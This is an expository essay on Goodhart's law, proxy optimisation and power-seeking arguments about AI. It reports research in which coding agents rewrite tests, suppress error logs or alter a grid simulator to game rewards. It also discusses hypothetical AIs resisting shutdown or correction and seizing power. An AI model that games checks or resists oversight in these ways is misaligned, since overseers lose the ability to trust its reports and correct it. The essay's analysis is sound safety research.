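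If you rule out explosions, your mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. People don't think of most of the terrible ways to satisfy a request, so "get my mother out of the building" sounds much safer than it is. Each restriction blocks one bad outcome, and Yudkowsky argues that the restrictions would be complete only when they covered everything you value. In a note he added in 2024, he said the example is about how much information human values contain, not whether an AI could understand them. An AI might know that you want your mother alive and still move her as far from the building as possible, if distance is what it optimises.

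The danger also depends on how strongly the pump favours distance. Suppose that, without the pump, firefighters have a 1 in 10 chance of bringing her 50 metres away, and an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her 100 metres. If the pump requires only that she ends up outside, the rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. But if every extra ten metres makes a future ten times as likely to survive the resets, the two become equally likely. If every extra five metres has that effect, the explosion becomes 100,000 times as likely as the rescue.

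Some readers have therefore objected that only wishes for very unlikely outcomes are unsafe. Others replied that the pump works with physical probabilities, which may be very different from our guesses about fires. The first objection is partly right, since a weak push mostly produces ordinary outcomes, but it doesn't help someone whose mother has almost no chance of an ordinary rescue.

### The best of a noisy list

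El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a proxy as the true value plus an error:

M = G + ξ,

where M is an option's score, G is its true value and ξ is the error. Suppose the value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each accounts on average for half of the winning score, and the winner's true value is about 2.3.

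Anyone who took the score at face value will be disappointed. But the selection was still well worth making, since an option chosen at random would be worth 0 and even a perfect judge would get only 3.2. Choosing from a million options instead raises the winner's average true value to 3.4.

The score becomes less informative near the top. Its correlation with true value is 0.71 among all the options but only 0.25 among the best-scoring thousandth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign because the true value keeps rising while the correlation falls towards zero. They show that it can also occur when the value and the error are correlated, provided the two are jointly normal and the value varies more than the error. Under joint normality, average true value is a linear function of the score, so a proxy that starts out useful never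 becomes harmful.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One example is a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so an error above 2x is only eight times less likely than an error above x.

Suppose half of all options are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. We score each option by adding an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.87 to its value, then keep only the options with the highest scores. The share of these that are good depends on the kind of error.

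| Options kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top half | 72% | 76% | 88% |
| Top tenth | 90% | 76% | 78% |
| Top hundredth | 97% | 76% | 65% |
| Top thousandth | 99% | 76% | 57% |
| Top millionth | 99.8% | 76% | 51% |

A good option starts one point ahead, so it can pass any threshold with an error one point smaller than a bad option needs. With normal errors, this advantage matters more as the threshold rises. With exponential errors, it always makes a good option 3.2 times as likely to pass. With power-law errors, it almost disappears at high thresholds, because an error above 99 is only about 3% more likely than an error above 100. The strictest selection is then hardly better than choosing at random, although keeping the top half worked very well.

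El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same patterns for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They estimate that, with power-law errors, selection can become counterproductive when the share of options kept falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and value. With a correlation of 0.9, that share is about half. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule applies to true values with an upper limit. If true value has a heavier tail than the error, an extreme score usually reflects an extremely good option, and strict selection works very well.

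*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a more general theorem. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the selected options back to the average for all options. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the selected options' average instead rises without limit.

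When errors are independent of true value, selection may end up no better than choosing at random, but it can't do worse on average, because a higher true value always makes an option more likely to pass. Selection can do worse than random choice only if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors. Although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, stricter selection makes the expected true value fall without limit.

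In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors tend to occur when true value is close to its minimum of zero. A lighter tail of errors then lowers the average value of high-scoring options. If errors above x have a probability of 1/x², options scoring above 100 have an average value of about 1/10,000. If the probability is 1/x⁴, the average is about 1/100,000,000, because only an even worse option produces so large an error. The example assumes this link between large errors and low value, but such links are plausible in practice, since an option that deceives the scorer may score highly for the same reason that it is bad.

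### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens.

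*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as in the best-of-1,000 example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this form is the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" In the normal model, applying Bayes' rule halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. It changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. An option that scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 1 has an expected value of 2, while one that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 has an expected value of 2.4.

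*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. Distance from a burning building is a good guide to safety for someone walking out of it, but not for someone flying through the air. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm and scored it with a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations would shape the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. But the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the version that did best on the goal.

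*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal (*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020). In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), informative answers may tend to be long. A model that learns to write longer answers will then score better without becoming more informative.

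*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when another agent games the proxy. For example, a student who steals the exam paper deliberately breaks the link between marks and knowledge. This form is the hardest to predict from past data, because the agent may start gaming the proxy only once it is able to, or once the proxy starts to matter.

### From reward models to coding agents

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as developers optimise a language model more strongly against a reward model (also called a preference model). They used a separate "gold" score to represent true quality. The reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score eventually began to fall. The gap between the two scores followed smooth curves, so the damage seemed predictable. But Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable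 models.

Models have since become more capable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents can rewrite the tests meant to check their work or suppress the error logs. The survey also covers research showing that larger models can be more prone to flattery because they are better at inferring what a user already believes. A curve fitted to models that only learned to give longer answers is a poor guide to either behaviour.

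Other results in the survey extend the 2022 findings to newer methods. Training directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, produces a similar decline, sometimes before the model finishes its first pass through the data. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller improvement. Reward models that reason before scoring do better in validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train other models against them.

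According to one analysis in the survey, a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished responses, including best-of-N. This can't be true for every kind of error, because independent normal errors produce no decline. The newer work shows that the problem extends beyond the method Gao and colleagues studied, but it gives no general rule for when the decline begins.

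### Things the proxy leaves out

A proxy may measure some things perfectly and omit others. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this in 2020, and Neth restates and criticises their results in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the model, the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty. Each has a lowest possible level, and raising any of them uses limited resources. The proxy includes only some of the features.

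If optimisation settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits must be at its lowest level there. Suppose some beauty remained that the proxy didn't count. Reducing it slightly would free resources that could produce more happiness and so raise the proxy score. The state would therefore not have had the highest possible proxy score.

In Neth's example, true utility is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness. From a starting point of 2 for each, happiness can rise to 4 while beauty stays the same, which increases true utility from 4 to 6. After that, happiness can rise further only if beauty falls. Happiness ends at 4.25 and beauty at 0, so beauty loses two points while happiness gains the last quarter-point. The final utility of 4.25 is slightly better than at the start, but if both features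 had started at 3, utility would have fallen from 6 to 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell went further, proving that optimising the proxy can push true utility below any chosen level if a compactness condition holds and the lowest possible level of some omitted feature is low enough. The compactness condition requires that the feasible states above any given level of true utility form a closed and bounded set when the features' lower limits are ignored.

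Neth objects that the lowest level may not be low enough, as when the example starts with 2 of each feature. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though a proxy can clearly fail under such a function. Neth proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance". This holds when some omitted feature is currently above its lowest level and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present. Optimising the proxy for long enough must then make things worse than they are now.

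Neth's version is easier to apply, but it assumes much of what it sets out to prove. Under the original theorem, the omitted feature will disappear, and under Actual Balance, nothing could make up for losing it. We still have to decide whether the loss of a particular feature would be that serious. Both versions also assume that every omitted feature competes with the measured ones for resources. If an employer measures only output, but exhausted workers produce less, maximising output will not drive the workers' health to its lowest level.

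### Knowing only that the estimate is wrong

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong shows that a helper can be right to maximise its proxy even when it knows the proxy is imperfect. Let U be the true objective, V the proxy and W = U − V the difference between them. If each possible W is exactly as likely as −W, the errors cancel out, so the expected true value of every plan equals its proxy value. The helper should then maximise the proxy as if it were correct.

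Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a moderate plan is worth 5 and an extreme plan has a proxy value of 10. The helper is sure of the first two figures, but thinks the extreme plan's true value is equally likely to be −5 or 25. The extreme plan's expected value is 10, so the helper should choose it.

Armstrong argues for restraint because our uncertainty is lopsided. Suppose a nail factory's proxy counts straight pieces of metal. As a powerful agent maximising this proxy gains control of the world's metal, we expect it to make more and more pieces and far fewer nails. For the proxy to be wrong in the opposite direction, the true objective would have to be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. So we know that maximising the proxy would probably be worse than some default course of action. In the example with three plans, if the helper knows that the extreme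 plan is worse than doing nothing, it can rule out 25 and choose the moderate plan.

One commenter pointed out that this knowledge may rule out only one plan. If a second extreme plan has a proxy value of 9 and its errors are still symmetrical, the helper will switch to that plan. Another commenter noted that the helper can't work out when to stop just from knowing that a feature is missing. It shouldn't start if the missing feature is valuable and resources are already fully used, but it has no need to stop if resources are unlimited. Armstrong accepts that his argument doesn't identify the true objective. To justify restraint, the helper needs to know which kinds of plan its proxy is likely to overrate, not just that proxies fail in general.

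### Helpers that keep learning

A helper could also remain uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI call this arrangement an assistance game. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot that expects to take the children to the park on Saturday. The park is on fire, and their mother is barricading the door and screaming at the robot to stop. A robot with a fixed goal would push past her, but one trying to satisfy her unknown preferences would treat her behaviour as evidence of what she wants and stay at home.

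The same reasoning can lead a helper to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to someone and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. But if the person knows whether the plan is good or bad, the helper can announce it and let them stop it. That is worth 6 on average, because the person will stop the plan only if it is bad.

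This advantage shrinks as the helper learns. When it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9. If the person makes the wrong decision one time in twenty, deferring is worth only 9.4, so the helper will prefer to ignore them. Ignoring them is reasonable if the helper's confidence is justified, but disastrous if the way it learns has led it to the wrong conclusion.

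Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The 2022 essay illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI's uncertainty about the colour gives it a reason to study people but no reason to let them switch it off, because it can resist, find out that they like red and then make red paperclips. Yudkowsky adds that if the AI expects further evidence to eventually stop being worth gathering, it can start protecting itself long before then, while it is still uncertain.

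Russell replied that the example gives the AI an absurd starting point, in which every possibility involves paperclips and everything people might really want has a probability of zero. A sensible helper would begin with a wide range of possibilities, act cautiously and ask permission. Even if it optimised something slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9% of the possible value, far more than they could achieve by themselves. He also rejected the complaint that learning preferences just moves the problem up a level. By analogy, he argued, someone who can't write down the square root of a trillion-digit number still makes progress by writing down a method for finding it.

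Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences could be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he thought any rule people now know how to state would lead the AI to settle on something far from what they want, and that the AI would then resist correction. He and Russell therefore disagree mainly about whether the helper can end up with a badly wrong estimate that no further evidence would change. Russell's use of the 99.9% figure assumes that the remaining error does little harm. That assumption needs its own argument, because the omitted-features model shows that even a small gap in the description can do a lot of harm.

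Asking people what they want can also change what they want. A commenter on Armstrong's essay noted that repeatedly asking someone what they find beautiful may alter their taste, and that an AI that chooses the questions could exploit their biases.

### How many bits a capable agent needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed proxy must contain to be safe. Their agent knows exactly how its actions affect the world and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. In their example, a coding agent that runs an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator that was supposed to test the change.

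They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold v set between these two cases. Their first theorem says that avoiding catastrophe requires

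I ≥ (1/p) × KL(v‖b).

I is the number of bits the proxy contains about the true objective. The value b is roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising the best objective someone could choose without any information, plus half a standard deviation. KL(v‖b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. Each outcome has some chance of being one that a capable agent could bring about, and p is the highest of these chances. A small p raises the requirement because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify about 1/p safe ones.

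If v is 0.5 and b is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger proxy, with millions or billions of outcomes that each take terabytes to specify. But when v is 0.5, halving b adds only half a bit to the divergence, so b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion for the divergence to reach a terabyte. Because they don't measure b or p for any real system, the theorem gives only a formula for the proxy's minimum size.

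The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes may be possible or impossible together. But if the groups are broad enough for p to be one in a thousand, the requirement in our example falls to 4,000 bits. Human preferences probably have much more structure than this model allows. Both theorems also assume that preferences are independent of what is achievable, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world. They therefore don't apply to a helper that keeps asking people what they want.

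### Limits on optimisation pressure

A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", shows why limiting an agent can help. The agent balances the proxy score against its KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, instead of always choosing the policy with the highest score. This multiplies each policy's probability in that random choice by e^(λ × expected proxy score), where λ is the optimisation pressure.

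Suppose there are a million policies. One exploits an error in the proxy, so its proxy score is 10 but its true value is −100. For the rest, the proxy score equals the true value, which is 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half.

| Pressure λ | Chance of the exploit | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.2% | −0.45 |
| 2 | 99% | −99 |

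A little pressure makes the good policies more likely while the exploit remains rare. The theorem guarantees that, however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy at some positive level of pressure does better than the best uninformed policy. The result requires that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. It gives no method for finding the right level, and in this example doubling the pressure from 0.5 to 1 turns a gain into a loss.

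Developers limit optimisation pressure by stopping training early or by penalising KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that the second method can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose one response in a million scores above 1,000. Raising the frequency of such responses to one in a thousand adds about 1 to the average score but less than 0.01 bits of KL divergence. If the high scores are rarer and higher still, the same gain requires even less divergence. A developer who watched only the KL divergence would think that almost no optimisation had happened.

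Kwa and colleagues looked for this problem in two open reward models and found scores that mostly appeared light-tailed. If used 1% of the time, the highest-scoring text they could find would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 while adding about 13 nats of divergence, so the exploit would not have been worthwhile in that model. They caution that future reward models may have heavier tails, and that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

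Another approach is to change the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can lead to the best possible state if the proxy always includes the features to which true utility is most and least sensitive, while the other features stay fixed. Neth objects that anyone who could measure those sensitivities would hardly need a proxy, and suggests a simpler approach: stopping when things start getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. People would only need to know the direction of change, but harm may appear late or have some other cause, and a capable AI may not let people stop it.

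Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They think severe failure is the likely default, because the conditions for a better result are narrow. But the mathematics shows only that the result depends on errors whose distribution we usually don't know. A stronger argument for a limit is that setting it too low loses some of the benefits but can be corrected later, while setting it too high may allow irreversible damage.

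## Optimisation power in arguments about powerful AI

The case for limiting how hard an AI optimises assumes that a powerful AI would be a strong optimiser. Writers defend that assumption in several ways, and they don't always mean the same thing by "optimisation power".

### Danger without a thinking machine

Yudkowsky spoke of a "powerful optimization process" partly to separate the question of whether a machine could be very dangerous from the question of whether it could really think, since people who doubt that it could think may conclude that it could never be very dangerous. *Optimization* points out that if a mechanical system breaks into computers across the internet, builds molecular machinery and kills everyone, the victims are just as dead even if the system was "not really intelligent". But an AI that can barely steer towards what it prefers can do little harm or good. Yudkowsky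 concluded that the notion of a powerful optimisation process is both necessary and sufficient for discussing AI that could help or hurt people worldwide.

The first half of this argument is convincing, since whether a system has an inner life makes no difference to what it does to a city's power supply. But the measure in bits doesn't pick out the dangerous systems. The short program that prints ten million alternating bits scores 9,999,999 bits and is harmless, while the imaginary AI that enclosed a star because of a coin toss scores at most one. Danger depends on how much a system can change the things other people care about, and whether they can stop it, but the score measures only how high the result ranks in the system's own ordering. We could choose an outcome space and a baseline that reflect danger, but then that choice, rather than the measure itself, would mostly determine which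 systems scored as dangerous.

*Measuring Optimization Power* describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so we measure it by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that we should count lines of code as spent, not produced. Memory and processing power are likewise resources used, so they belong in the denominator.

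"Cross-domain" excludes specialists. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* compares bees, which build hives, with beavers, which build dams. Neither can do the other's job, but a person can learn from watching both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

In response to Hanson's question about wealth and power, one reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is using the intelligence of the engineers who designed it. Dividing optimisation power by the resources used accounts for this, because the buyer spent money that a cleverer person might not have needed. But a government that fears being overthrown by an AI has no reason to divide by resources, because it would lose power even if the AI needed thousands of hired people or an enormous data centre to win. Efficiency matters for a different claim, that a system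 with few resources could overtake those who have many.

That claim also depends on the domain. Another reader pointed out that intelligence doesn't help at a fair roulette table, helps a little at blackjack, and helps a great deal at chess. Nobody has shown where war, politics or business fall in this range, and we can infer little about that from skill at chess.

Yudkowsky used simpler words in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, which divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. The friend driving to the airport predicts that a traffic light is about to change, and steers by finding a series of turns that ends at the airport. Events can show that a prediction was wrong, so good predictors of the same events should come to agree. Nothing similar makes good steerers agree on where to steer, as the friend and the kidnapper show.

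### Design effort and the intelligence explosion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "optimisation power" for something else. He asked how fast an AI might improve once it could help with its own design, and wrote

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power here is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to improve the system by a given amount.

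Suppose an AI does all the design work on itself, and the effort it supplies is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, at a rate of cI for some constant c. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate becomes cI², and the equation gives infinite intelligence after a finite time. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, it cancels out the AI's growing effort, and intelligence grows at a constant rate. The equation therefore doesn't settle whether there would be an intelligence explosion, because that depends on how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves.

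Effort of this kind is an input, while Yudkowsky's bits measure a result, so a system's score in bits can't be substituted for effort in Bostrom's equation. In a random search, for example, doubling the number of attempts yields only about one more bit. If bits replaced effort, doubling the AI's intelligence would add a fixed amount to its rate of improvement instead of doubling that rate, and growth would be only slightly faster than linear instead of exponential. Real research is not random search, so this example is not a forecast of how fast an AI would improve.

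METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on the equation's left-hand side. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's news report on the assessment, *METR* (2026), gives the details. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

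A doubled rate means the ratio of effort to recalcitrance has doubled, but it doesn't show which of the two changed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40% of the current rate. This assumes that the contributions add up and that AI contributed nothing before. Bostrom's explosion begins in earnest after the crossover, his term for the point at which most of the improvement starts to come from the system itself. On these rough figures, Anthropic had not reached the crossover but may have been close.

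To separate effort from recalcitrance, we would need to measure effort directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, and how companies allocate their computing power. Anthropic writes that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. But METR found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

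These findings support the first step of Bostrom's argument, in which AI does design work and that work speeds up progress. They are weaker evidence for the later steps, in which each gain has to produce further gains without a matching rise in recalcitrance. Outsiders also have to take much of the findings on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

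### Why strong optimisers might seek power

An AI that steers towards a harmless outcome might still resist being switched off, because it can do more to bring about that outcome if it keeps running. Money, computers and influence are likewise useful for almost any aim. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives the best-known formal version of this idea.

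Their theorem concerns an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. It compares two actions, where the second leaves open a counterpart to every long-run outcome the first leaves open, and others besides. For any assignment of rewards to states, if the agent cares enough about the distant future, the second action is optimal under at least half of the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while escaping leaves many possible futures, so escaping is best for most ways of assigning rewards.

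A small example shows where the result comes from. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. In one, somebody has switched it off. If it stays on, it can choose freely among the other three. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and being switched off comes first in six of them. An agent that wants its top-ranked outcome will therefore stay on under the other 18.

Turner and colleagues don't measure optimisation in bits, but doing so shows that the harder an agent optimises, the fewer goals allow it to accept being switched off. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and being switched off is one of them. An agent content with any outcome in the top half (at least 1 bit) can accept being switched off in half of all possible rankings of the outcomes, while an agent that insists on the best outcome (10 bits) can accept it in only one ranking in 1,024. In general, an agent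 that insists on at least *b* bits can accept being switched off in a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the rankings.

However, the share of rankings is not the probability that an AI will have one of them. Developers don't choose an AI's preferences at random, and they could try to train a system that ranks being switched off very highly when somebody asks for it. To make a forecast from the theorem, we need to know which preferences training tends to produce. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later showed, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), that results of this kind can hold even if an agent isn't perfectly optimal. The agent only needs to be one that small changes to its settings can redirect to many different targets, like the robot that could take a vase anywhere. But that result is still based on counting settings, and doesn't show which ones a developer will end up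 with.

In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the step from the theorems to a catastrophe. Power in the theorems is roughly the ability to do well under many different rewards, which an agent gets by keeping its options open. Pac-Man does this by dodging ghosts, without seizing control of anything. The argument about AI needs the much stronger claim that an agent would take so much power that humanity loses its own.

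The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), he finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it often helps us predict what an agent will do, because we can't always say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Whether control of a port or a television station gives more power, for example, depends on whether the agent wants to move grain or win an election. Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would include control of both the port and the station.

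The exception matters because it covers the case that worries people most. It also makes the argument conditional on the AI having a realistic route to control over everything. An AI without one may have many reasons to do what it is told, whatever its goals, and the theorem doesn't account for those reasons.

### Values that agree until somebody has the power to act on them

People with very different ideas of a good life can agree that a town needs clean water. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought, considers whether such agreement would last in a technologically advanced future. It claims that value systems which recommend much the same things at low optimisation power may recommend very different things at high power.

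Suppose two people both want the first 100 units of any budget to go on food, medicine and shelter. One wants to spend the rest on art and the other on wilderness. With a budget of 100 units they agree on how to spend all of it, but with a million units they disagree about 99.99% of it, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

More optimisation doesn't always make disagreement this serious. Suppose instead that two people's valuations of the options are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. The first person picks her favourite from a random list, and we measure in bits how highly that choice ranks in each person's own ordering.

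| Options on the list | Average score by her ordering | Average score by his ordering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.2 bits | about 3.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 bits | about 17.5 bits |

The gap grows from about a third of a bit to more than three bits, so their values do diverge. But he is far better off with her choice from the long list than with his own from the short one. He would have reason to object only if he could have chosen from the long list himself, or if they could have struck a bargain, a possibility that Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss.

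Measuring in bits makes the claim easier to state here, because a single outcome has one score for each ordering. But we can't use bits to tell which of the two examples is more like real moral disagreement. That depends on whether people's values differ mainly in what they would do with a surplus, and whether one person's gains use up what the other cares about. The same conditions determined whether a faulty proxy did any harm.

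### Are language models optimisers in this sense?

All four arguments concern systems that steer the future. A language model is first trained to predict text, so we can't assume that the arguments apply to it. Researchers have tested whether they do in several ways, mostly with models that have since been surpassed.

One approach is to look for a preference ordering. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, then fitted utilities to their choices. Larger models were more consistent, and in the largest, the chance of finding a circular preference among three outcomes fell below 1%. When asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

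A consistent ranking of outcomes is only part of optimisation, since a person can consistently prefer sun to rain without trying to change the weather. Similarly, a model's answers to a questionnaire don't show that it will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked at actions in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They asked how much of its ability a model uses when somebody gives it a goal. In one task, the model has to measure blocks, with some error in each measurement, and use them to build a tall tower. Separate subtasks show how well the model can measure and plan, and the researchers use these to predict how well it would do if it tried its best. Their measure is in effect

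(actual result − random result) / (predicted best result − random result).

If random stacking gave a height of 60, full use of the model's abilities would give 100, and the model reached 80, it would score 0.5. The score separates ability from effort, which Yudkowsky's bits can't do, since a capable system that isn't trying may reach the same outcome as a less capable one that is. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. They often took fewer measurements than they could have, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

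*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, studies how models fail. A strong optimiser with the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time, while a confused system should err differently on each attempt. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance, and the paper defines a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, a system that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A system that answers 6 and 14 equally often has the same average squared error, but all from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

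On every task tested, models' failures became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were more incoherent than smaller ones. This is evidence against the picture of a system that pursues a mistaken goal with great precision. But incoherence is measured as the share of error that isn't systematic, so a model that gets almost everything right can have high incoherence because it has few systematic mistakes left. The results are also weak evidence about the rare failures that could do most harm, which may not be typical.

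We can also apply Flint's test, which is to disturb a system and see whether it still reaches its target. A coding agent passes this test if it runs its program, finds an error, tries another approach and gets the program working. It steers for as long as the task lasts, towards a target that somebody else chose. Arguments about power-seeking also require preferences that last from one task to the next and that the system will act on without being asked. None of these three studies shows or rules out that language models have such preferences.

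### Can prediction stand in for steering?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. They agreed that companies may need to slow down but disagreed about what to measure.

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity, and the two measures always rank models in the same order. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain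 as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

This is a logarithm of a probability, like Yudkowsky's measure, but a predictor does well when it assigns high probability to what happens, whereas an optimiser does well when the outcome ranks high in its preference ordering and would have been very improbable without it. Perplexity involves no preference ordering. A model that perfectly predicted the moves of poor chess players would have very low perplexity, but it would lose to any good player if it played the moves it expected.

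*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the various techniques for making models useful mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects that it will become harder to check what models are doing, and that models will more often notice when they are being tested. He therefore proposes that companies promise not to cross a given limit on the loss until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

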